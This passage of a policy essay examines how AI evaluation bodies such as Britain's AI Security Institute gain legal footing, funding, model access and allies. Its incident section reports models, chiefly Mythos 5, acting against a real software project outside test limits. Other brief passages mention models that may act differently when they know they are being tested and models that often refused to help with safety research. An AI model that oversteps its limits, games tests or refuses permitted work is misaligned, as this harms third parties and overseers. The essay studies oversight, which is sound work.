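An institute can still accept credits if it plans for losing them. It could pay for its most important tests with public money and use credits only for extra ones, so no permanent job depends on them. It could also ask every developer for the same terms, agree on a fixed period that doesn't depend on the results, and publish what it receives. Having more than one donor also helps, most of all when one developer's models can replace another's. If OpenAI withdrew its credits from the Biosecurity Lab, the scientists could probably move much of their work to Anthropic's models. But an institute that needed to test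 OpenAI's next model couldn't use Anthropic's credits to do it.

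## Obtaining a legal basis

A government can start testing AI models without a new law. Most existing bodies began with a minister's announcement, because a ministry can usually hire scientists and publish research under the powers it already has. A statutory basis, meaning an act of the legislature that creates a body or gives it duties or powers, takes much longer to get, and its value depends on what the act contains.

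An act can establish a body in law, so that a minister can't close it without going back to the legislature. It can impose duties that somebody must carry out whether or not the current minister likes them. It can grant powers over companies, such as a right to demand access to a model. It can also protect the body's funding or leadership, for instance by giving the director a fixed term, though few acts do all four.

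| Body | Existence | Duties | Powers over companies | Protected money or leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Only as a function of the Commission | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| South Korea | The minister "may" run an institute | A list of tasks | None of its own | No guaranteed sum |
| Japan | Only through its host agency | None in the AI act | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No | No |
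| United States | No | Only NIST's general duties on AI | No | A one-year funding ceiling |

Canada, Singapore, France, India and Australia also set up their institutes by executive decision. Canada's government had proposed an AI and Data Act with a new commissioner to help enforce it, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### The laws in Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act grants by far the strongest powers. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can demand access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15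 million, whichever is higher. The developers' obligations began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. They were mainly meant to postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. They would also put the AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

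However, the AI Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The office can use Article 92 only to determine whether a developer is complying when documents have not settled the question, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm. It therefore has no guaranteed access to a model before release, though the British institute has often had such access by voluntary agreement.

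The AI Office's legal tasks would remain even if the office closed, because Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to it in the act legally means the Commission. The Commission could therefore give the work to another department without amending the act.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, more than a year after the country's institute opened. Article 12 allows but does not require the science minister to operate an AI safety institute, so a minister could let it close without breaking the law. The article also lists the institute's tasks, such as analysing risks and researching how to evaluate models. The act gives powers over companies to the minister rather than the institute. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce their risks and send the minister the results. The maximum fine for ignoring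 a corrective order is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is negligible for a leading AI company.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 set up a strategy headquarters of ministers under the prime minister. The Act has no fines and does not establish Japan's AI Safety Institute. Closing the institute would not take legislation, although abolishing the agency that hosts it would, because the agency has its own statute.

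### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. Jones (2026) recounts how this commitment weakened in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. In its first King's Speech, the annual list of planned laws, the new government undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill.

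In July 2025 an MP asked whether the technology secretary planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She did not mention the institute. In October a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. The minister who replied, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described its research and repeated the point about existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament. Neither minister promised or ruled out a law giving the institute such powers.

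Regulating at the point of use works well for a hospital's diagnostic software, because a medical regulator already checks such products. It works much less well for a model that helps someone break into a company's network, because no regulator supervises that use and the developer is best placed to prevent it, before releasing the model.

The position had barely changed by October 2026. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material in Britain can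 be sued by the owners, but that is different from a ban.

Even if Narayan were right about copyright, his argument would cover only models that companies train in Britain. The models the institute most needs to test come from American companies, and British copyright law gives it no access to them. Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a "new global code" on AI, but he has not committed to a law on the institute.

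There is little sign of public pressure for a legal basis either. A May 2025 petition asked Parliament to give the institute legal authority to evaluate models before their release in Britain. Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025) showed 15 signatures and a forecast of 84. A petition needs 10,000 signatures to get a government response.

An act would probably protect the institute's existence less than its supporters hope, because a British government with a majority can repeal what an earlier one passed. The Audit Commission, which checked the spending of local councils, had its own statute. Ministers announced its abolition in August 2010, but Parliament had to pass another act first, so it stayed open until March 2015. The statute did not protect its function in the meantime, and the commission handed its audit work and audit staff to private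 firms long before it closed.

The case for legal powers is stronger. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an institute whose work centres on access to models before release, and they say this access has been under threat. A right to demand access would help most when a company refuses it. But Britain is a fairly small market, so a developer that disliked the law could delay its release there. It could also hand over the minimum and stop the informal conversations from which testers learn a great deal.

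A reserve power might avoid most of this. The institute would keep its voluntary agreements, and ministers could compel access only after a developer had refused a written request. Developers that already cooperate would notice little change, and the others would know that refusing could lead to compulsion.

### Bills to put the American centre into law

The American centre exists only because a Commerce Secretary created it, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out. If a later secretary closed it, NIST would still have its general duties on AI standards and measurement, so some of the work might continue elsewhere in the agency.

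The most detailed attempt to fix this is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that the House Science Committee approved on 25 June 2026. It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a centre in NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director would have to evaluate leading American models and those of foreign adversaries, and set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers, but would have no power to regulate. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at up to the vice president's official salary.

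If the bill had been law at the start of 2026, the White House could still have removed Collin Burns in April, because the bill gives the director no fixed term. After Chris Fall resigned in July, NIST's director could still have filled in for months, because the three-month deadline for appointing a director runs from the act's passage and covers only the first appointment. The halt to publishing assessments would have been harder to defend, since the bill leaves publication to the director's judgment. But a director whom the White House could dismiss would probably have accepted the halt.

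The bill would also have required the secretary to keep the centre open. The centre's director would have had a seat in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send findings directly to the National Security Council. That might have given the centre's tests more weight when the government blocked two of Anthropic's models that summer.

Its clause on confidentiality is more worrying. Nothing a developer shares with the centre could become public without the developer's consent, so a company could perhaps block a report that relied on its private information. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the related activity. The clause is meant to make companies comfortable with sharing, but read literally, it could stop officials from acting on a danger the centre found in a voluntary test, if the finding depended on what the developer had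 shared.

The whole section would also expire five years after enactment. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the centre would lose its legal basis in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

Senator Todd Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in February 2026, is broader. It would establish the centre, a consortium of outside organisations, and a programme of testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. According to Congress.wiki, the standards and tests would be voluntary, the testbeds would end after seven years, and federal auditors would review the work. The bill had made no progress by May.

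That text then went into a much larger draft, the Great American AI Act, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. The draft would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). That is five times the sum in Obernolte's bill, but the draft would also override state AI laws for three years, which ties the centre's legal basis to one of the most contentious questions in American AI policy. A founder who wants a statute quickly would do better with a short bill that few people oppose.

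Even short bills have moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could stop a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

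| Proposal | Who would test models | Main power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Developers need approval before release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft of 2 December |

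The SAFE AI Act would change the American centre most. It would let the centre require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). In November, the sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were still asking experts to comment on the text.

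The other two proposals raise the question of who should hold the expertise. If private organisations do the testing, the government needs only enough staff to license and check them, though those staff would still have to be able to judge the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for similar rules, argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right to me on the numbers, since five companies are unlikely to support several competing auditors that don't depend on them for most of their income.

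None of the three is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, has not formally joined her revised version. The Democrats will control Congress from January, which probably improves the odds of a vote, but a Republican president could still veto any bill that passes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

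Unlike proposals that favour the existing centre, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing compulsory but put it in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would give testing a firm legal basis but could make the centre that now performs it redundant.

The Trump administration has shown that a government can stop a model without a new law. In its executive order of 2 June 2026, the administration said it did not intend to create a mandatory licence for AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other steps amounted to a licensing regime. A testing body may therefore not need powers of its own if another part of government has them, but it does need a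 right to be heard before officials use them.

### What a statute can cost

Legislation may take effect too slowly to keep up with AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If progress continued at the rate the British institute estimated in early 2026, models could complete hacking tasks about fourteen times as long by the end of those 18 months.

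A law can also fix a poor criterion in place. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply to developers whose systems exceed a threshold of computing power. A company that found a more efficient way to train could build an equally dangerous model below that threshold. Obernolte's bill handles this better, because the centre would publish its own definition of the models it covers and update that definition when necessary.

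Companies may share less with a body that can punish them. The Washington Examiner reported industry objections to the audits and data-sharing in a bipartisan bill to codify the centre. A developer that now tells testers about a weakness it only partly understands might first ask its lawyers whether the information could lead to a fine. The size of this effect is uncertain because the European powers are only a few months old. Separating the testers from the officials who impose penalties should reduce the effect, as long as the testers can still report serious dangers.

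Legislatures also create offices that nobody staffs. The original FRONTIER Act relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, license the auditors and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill created this post in a single line of its definitions. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) shows that the official would have had 180 days to complete three sets of rules, though a new office could easily take that long to hire its first lawyers.

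Understaffing matters more once companies must wait for test results before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a legal testing requirement would constrain companies only as far as the centre has the capacity to test. If the SAFE AI Act put ten government evaluators in each of five companies, that would take 50 people, and the centre had fewer than about 67 staff in total in July 2026. The centre would have to either delay releases, which would anger the companies and their allies in Congress, or approve models after a cursory check.

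A weak statute can be worse than none. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that if the bill passed, Congress might consider the matter settled and not pass stronger rules. This fear is reasonable because Congress legislates on a given technology so rarely that an institution may have to operate under its first statute for decades.

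These drawbacks mostly bear on when to legislate and how to draft the law. A new body gains little from a long legal text, because nobody yet knows what it needs, and its supporters could put that political effort into securing staff and money instead. Once the body can test models reliably, a short statute that secures its existence and duties seems clearly worth passing. A government that gives the body powers over companies should also give it the staff to use them.

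### Clauses that bear on durability

The wording of a few clauses decides most of what a statute is worth to the body.

| Clause | Wording that helps | Wording that leaves the body exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | The minister must establish and maintain the body | The minister may operate it, or a definition merely mentions it |
| Duties | The body must test important new models and report to named decision-makers | The body may study certain subjects |
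| Leadership | A fixed term and a deadline for filling every vacancy | A deadline for the first appointment only |
| Publication | The body publishes by a set date unless it records a security reason | A head whom ministers can dismiss decides |
| Access | Ministers can compel access if a developer refuses | Voluntary agreements only |
| Use of information | Trade secrets stay confidential, with an exception for serious danger | A ban on any regulatory use |
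| Scope | The body updates the definition of the models it covers | A fixed threshold in the act |
| Hiring | A lasting exemption for technical posts | A low cap or an early expiry date |
| Money | A minimum sum for the body itself, over several years | A ceiling, or an authorisation without an appropriation |
| Start dates | Money and hiring begin before companies' obligations | Everything begins on the same day |
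| Expiry | A compulsory review, after which the body continues by default | The body ends unless the legislature acts |
| Transfer | Duties, staff and records move together | No provision |

The leadership clause needs particular care in the United States. A federal law limits how long an acting official can fill most posts that require Senate confirmation, usually to 210 days, but it does not cover the centre's director, whose post does not require confirmation. Even if it did, the limit would not have run out by early December for a post that fell vacant in July. A 90-day limit would be more useful for a body whose subject changes every few months.

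A fixed term also gives the director less protection than it seems to if the president can ignore it. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped presidents from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, so a similar rule for the centre's director might not survive in court. Congress could instead require advance notice and written reasons, as it does for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct in federal agencies. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without that notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

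Expiry dates are a harder choice because they can win the votes of legislators who distrust a new agency. They had no clear effect on how long New Deal bodies lasted, but many of an AI body's staff might leave for companies in the year before an uncertain renewal. A sponsor who has to accept an expiry date could ask for one at least a year after a presidential election, so that a new administration has time to judge the body by its work before deciding whether to renew it.

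## Winning access to models and allies

Few evaluation bodies can force a developer to hand over a model. The EU AI Office now can, but most others depend on developers agreeing to share. Evaluation bodies also need allies inside and outside government who would object if a minister closed or ignored them.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained how agencies get into that position in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He asked why, around 1900, the US Post Office and the Department of Agriculture came to write much of their own policy while the Interior Department did not. To him, an agency has autonomy when politicians go along with its officials' plans despite preferring something else. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture earned their autonomy in Carpenter's account, whereas Fukuyama treats autonomy as something political masters grant.

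Middle-level officials, who usually stayed longer than their political chiefs, won support by building a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else could do as well. Their supporters came from groups with little else in common, so overruling them would have hurt a politician of either party politically. The US Post Office, for example, won the right to run savings banks in 1910 despite opposition from bankers, and a parcel service soon afterwards despite opposition from private delivery companies.

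The Post Office had customers in every congressional district, but hardly any voter has ever used an AI evaluation body. Its supporters therefore have to be organisations, and it needs to offer each of them something they can't easily get elsewhere.

### Building a reputation with tests and tools

Britain's AI Security Institute has built its reputation mainly by publishing its results and giving away its software. Its best-known tool is Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests of AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, and they think it could become the industry standard.

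Free software creates a fairly weak tie, because users could copy Inspect and carry on without the institute. They would find it harder to replace the people who maintain it and keep writing new tests. Foreign institutes that use Inspect can also compare results or run joint tests with little extra work, which gives them a reason to stay in touch.

The published research reaches different readers. A study of how AI models persuade people appeared in *Science*, a journal that academics highly respect. Another study, listed on the AI Security Institute's website, compared the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister can use that figure to estimate roughly how long the country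 has to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes available to everyone.

Other organisations can also do such work, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits. The institute still stands apart because it can combine unreleased models from rival companies with secret government knowledge about weapons and hackers. If it lost access to either, it would be much easier to replace.

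### What each ally gets

The security agencies learn what new models could do for an attacker without having to recruit dozens of AI researchers. In return, the institute gets allies that ministers take seriously and few people would accuse of being hostile to business. Their support has influenced what the institute studies. When Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, explained the change of name from "safety" to "security" in a letter to Parliament, he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns.

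The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, saw the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, it warned that such systems themselves threaten national security because they are easy to attack. An evaluation body that relies on security agencies may therefore lose supporters who care more about discrimination or civil liberties.

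AI companies that share their models get expert testing at little cost, and people trust a public body's findings more than the companies' own. Anthropic, for instance, gave the British institute an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute tested whether that model and three others would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, a reassuring result for Anthropic, but it also found a fault. The early version and one other model often refused to help with safety research at all.

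In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that its work with companies, the security community and foreign partners had made models more secure, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The government was judging its own policy, and it is hard to separate the institute's contribution from what the companies would have done anyway.

An institute can give legislators expert testimony from someone who isn't selling anything. Legislators are probably the easiest allies to win, since they mostly want time and answers, but the British institute nearly lost their goodwill in 2026. A committee of MPs asked in July to meet its staff and got no date until September, when the institute offered one during a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to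 work together with Parliament". The institute had changed directors and hosts that summer, which may explain the delay. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) recounts that the institute gave evidence on 13 October, at a hearing where MPs also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with it.

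Institutes give outside scientists tools, data and money. The AI Security Institute says it can give out more than £15 million in grants. Its advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. Scientists can vouch for an institute's methods, and they train the people it later hires.

Foreign partners get methods they could not have developed alone, but they can also do an institute a great deal of harm. In September 2026, for example, the White House interfered with the British institute's access to American models.

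Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute also win the support of British firms that test and certify AI systems for customers. They credit this industry with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. The institute could supply the firms with shared tools and help set the standards they must meet to win government work. Firms with employees in many constituencies would be the closest thing the institute could have to the Post Office's customers. However, the change would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, and it would take up technical staff's time.

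### Voluntary access agreements

A voluntary access agreement is a non-binding arrangement in which a developer lets a public body test its models. The developer usually provides a version of the model before release, answers technical questions, and sometimes switches off the filters that block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't have these filters removed, but testers need them off to measure the model's full ability. In return, the body privately tells the developer what it found, ideally with enough time to fix any problems.

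Britain signed broad, legally non-binding memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and the institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The American centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its original name. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the centre a new list of tasks, which included making such agreements.

Either side can end an agreement of this kind at any time, and events in 2026 showed that the developer's own government can suspend one too. In June, the US government temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. CNBC's sources said in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government began deciding in July which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the government approved releases.

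Anthropic then released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to selected American organisations only. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model the same week. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

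The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first because "they're American companies". President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham had met in New York two days before the report.

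On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer line on international AI safety, but gave no reason for the change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, the time between the two press reports. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 forty days before the reversal, so for that model the interruption probably lasted more than twice as long.

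The British arrangements were working again by early December, at least with OpenAI. The institute tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, which must have required the company's help. Anthropic has also been free to share its models since October. The American centre was still testing new models in July, although the government has stopped it from publishing its assessments.

If all its agreements with developers ended, a body could still test most closed models once they went on sale, but only with the filters on and too late to influence the release. It could also test open-weight models without asking anyone, which would show it abilities roughly four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. It would have no access to models like Mythos 5.1, which only approved customers can use. As developers restrict more of their most dangerous models in this way, voluntary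 access becomes more valuable and harder to replace.

A British law would not fully solve this problem. If London ordered an American company to share a model and Washington asked it not to, the company would probably do as Washington asked. The institute needs allies inside a foreign government to overcome that government's objections. The obvious ally in Washington is the American centre, which has tested models with the institute, but the September request came from a different office with more influence over the White House.

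### The July 2026 incident

The British institute's reputation was most at risk in the summer of 2026. During a routine cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against a real open-source software project and the people who run it, without being told to. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. It told GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and then published an account on 4 August.

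The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records that models took 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and an OpenAI model took two. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The institute also admitted its own mistakes. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access, and had been too slow to reconsider that decision as models became more capable. They had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and they had set up some tasks incorrectly. The institute said it would now allow internet access only where staff could justify it, monitor tests live and check past tests for similar behaviour. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

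The disclosure gave critics plenty of material. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". But *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), an article in the civil service's trade press, described the incident largely in the institute's own words. The institute would have had much less control over the story if it had waited for the software project to complain.

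Anthropic had reason to be annoyed, since a government institute had just published unflattering findings about its model. The company investigated and published its own findings on 23 October, the same day the institute published a second report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that the institute had left internet access on and that the filters used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. Both organisations judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that they disagreed in public about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

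The evidence suggests that the incident did not lead Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 five weeks later. The American official gave a different reason, the request also covered OpenAI, and OpenAI had let the institute test Astra in early September even though one of its models had been involved in July.

Politicians hardly seem to have held the incident against the institute. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister on 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She based the question on a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, and did not mention the institute's own. The Treasury announced the institute's extra £120 million on 24 October. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for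 growth* (2026) called the institute's work "invaluable". That committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, and is chaired by Liam Byrne, who had written the angry letter in September.

Doubts about the institute's role remained. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose, but linked the question to growing calls for regulation.

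The institute probably kept its support because it found the problem itself, published a report within a week and accepted part of the blame. It was also lucky that a person reviewing the code noticed something was wrong. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. If the same test had damaged software that hospitals used, a prompt and honest report might not have saved the director's job. Carpenter and Lewis found that politicians learn about young agencies mostly from their failures, and a first failure without victims is a mild one. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents that summer, so the institute did not look unusually careless.

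The institute also said it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour. The argument is convenient for an organisation whose own settings helped cause the incident, but it is partly true. The tests did reveal how these models could behave, which gave ministers a stronger reason to want someone studying them.

### Does relying on goodwill lead to capture?

An agency is captured when the industry it oversees steers its work to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. An evaluation body that needs a company's permission to work seems especially vulnerable to capture. Without being asked, its staff might soften a report, delay it until after a product launch or avoid a subject the company dislikes, because they know the company could withdraw its permission.

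People also move between government and AI companies. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. She called this a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford had helped set up the taskforce that the institute grew out of, though he did not work for the institute itself.

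Carpenter, who later edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) with David Moss, wanted a strict standard of proof for claims of capture. A critic should show what the public interest required, that the agency moved away from it, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Evidence that an agency is close to an industry, or that the industry likes a decision, isn't enough.

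By that standard, nobody has shown that the British institute is captured. It published damaging findings about a model from one of its most important partners, then disagreed with that partner in public. It also told the Prime Minister that the industry's safety methods have serious limits. But this evidence covers only what the institute chose to publish. Outsiders don't know which findings it left out or whether developers asked for changes to its reports, which is where capture would most likely occur.

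The usual reply to the charge is that access has to come first and authority can follow. A new body that began with legal threats would learn little from the companies, and its staff wouldn't yet know what to demand. The Department of Agriculture, one of the agencies Carpenter studied, is a good precedent. From 1883, its chief chemist, Harvey Wiley, ran a laboratory that tested food for harmful or fraudulent ingredients and published the results, but could not punish anyone. Some food companies, including Heinz, supported him because honest producers were losing sales to cheaper rivals. In 1906 Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act and gave his laboratory a central part in enforcing it.

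Wiley had to wait 23 years, which is a long time by the standards of AI. After the 2024 election, the British government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has not done so. Part of the difficulty is that the case for a law looks weak while voluntary access works well. The interruption in September probably strengthened that case more than three years of successful tests did. Two months later, the Commons committee named the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework.

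The reply is right about the order, but authority does not follow automatically. When a company or a foreign government gives legislators a reason to act, a body has to be ready and already have allies among them.

Until that happens, a few inexpensive rules would reduce the risk of capture. The body and the developer could agree before each test what the body may publish and how long the developer has to comment, so that they don't negotiate these terms after a bad result. The body could also publish a yearly list of which developers shared which models, and how long before release. In May 2024 a Commons committee went further and asked the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing, Wired-Gov reported. Naming developers costs almost nothing and needs no new law. It would work best against companies that care about their reputation for safety, which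 are also the most likely to share their models anyway.

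## Keeping the body through a change of government

Britain, South Korea, Canada and Japan have all changed their head of government since setting up an evaluation body, and all four bodies still exist. Voters replaced the governing party in Britain in 2024 and South Korea in 2025. The governing party replaced its own leader in Canada in 2025, Britain in 2026 and Japan twice. A new party has more reason to drop what its opponents built, but a new leader of the same party may reorganise more, because they share their predecessor's manifesto and have to look different in some other way.

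### From Sunak to Starmer

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them". He announced the institute in November 2023 and lost a general election eight months later.

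Labour promised to keep the institute while it was still in opposition. *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) reported that Peter Kyle, the party's technology spokesman, made the commitment at an industry conference three weeks before the election. Kyle then became the minister responsible for the institute, so nobody had to persuade him of its value. The new government told the UK Parliament that a planned law would give the institute a "permanent remit", but it never introduced that law.

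The AI Security Institute's work carried on with little disruption. It kept its host and its founding director, Oliver Ilott, for more than a year after the election. Five months after the vote, its staff published their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 model. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and about 90 technical staff in August 2025, by which time Labour had given it a multi-year budget.

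The institute also survived a reshuffle in September 2025. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle, and Kanishka Narayan became the junior minister for the institute, as Transformer reported. Ilott was promoted within the science ministry at about the same time, and Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director.

### What the new name changed

Kyle changed the institute's name from "safety" to "security" in February 2025. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised other governments for worrying too much about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Ministers did not give this as their reason, but the new name was surely easier to defend in Washington.

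Kyle told Parliament in a written statement that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said much the same to UKAuthority. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported Kyle's assurance that the work "won't change" alongside his department's announcement that the institute would no longer focus on bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, warned in Fortune (2025) that the change could leave a whole range of harms unaddressed.

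Bias had been part of the institute's earlier work. When the UK government founded the institute, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to test for. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described a bias test that its staff had developed. They had a language model act as a friend and recommend careers to invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

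The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, makes it possible to compare the institute's priorities before and after the change.

| Subject | February 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, and biological and chemical weapons | One area, misuse | Two areas, cyber misuse and dual-use science |
| Models acting outside human control | An area of its own | An area of its own |
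| Strength of safeguards | An area of its own | A dedicated team |
| Crime | No separate area | A new area, with the Home Office |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of the work on autonomous systems | A new area, human influence |
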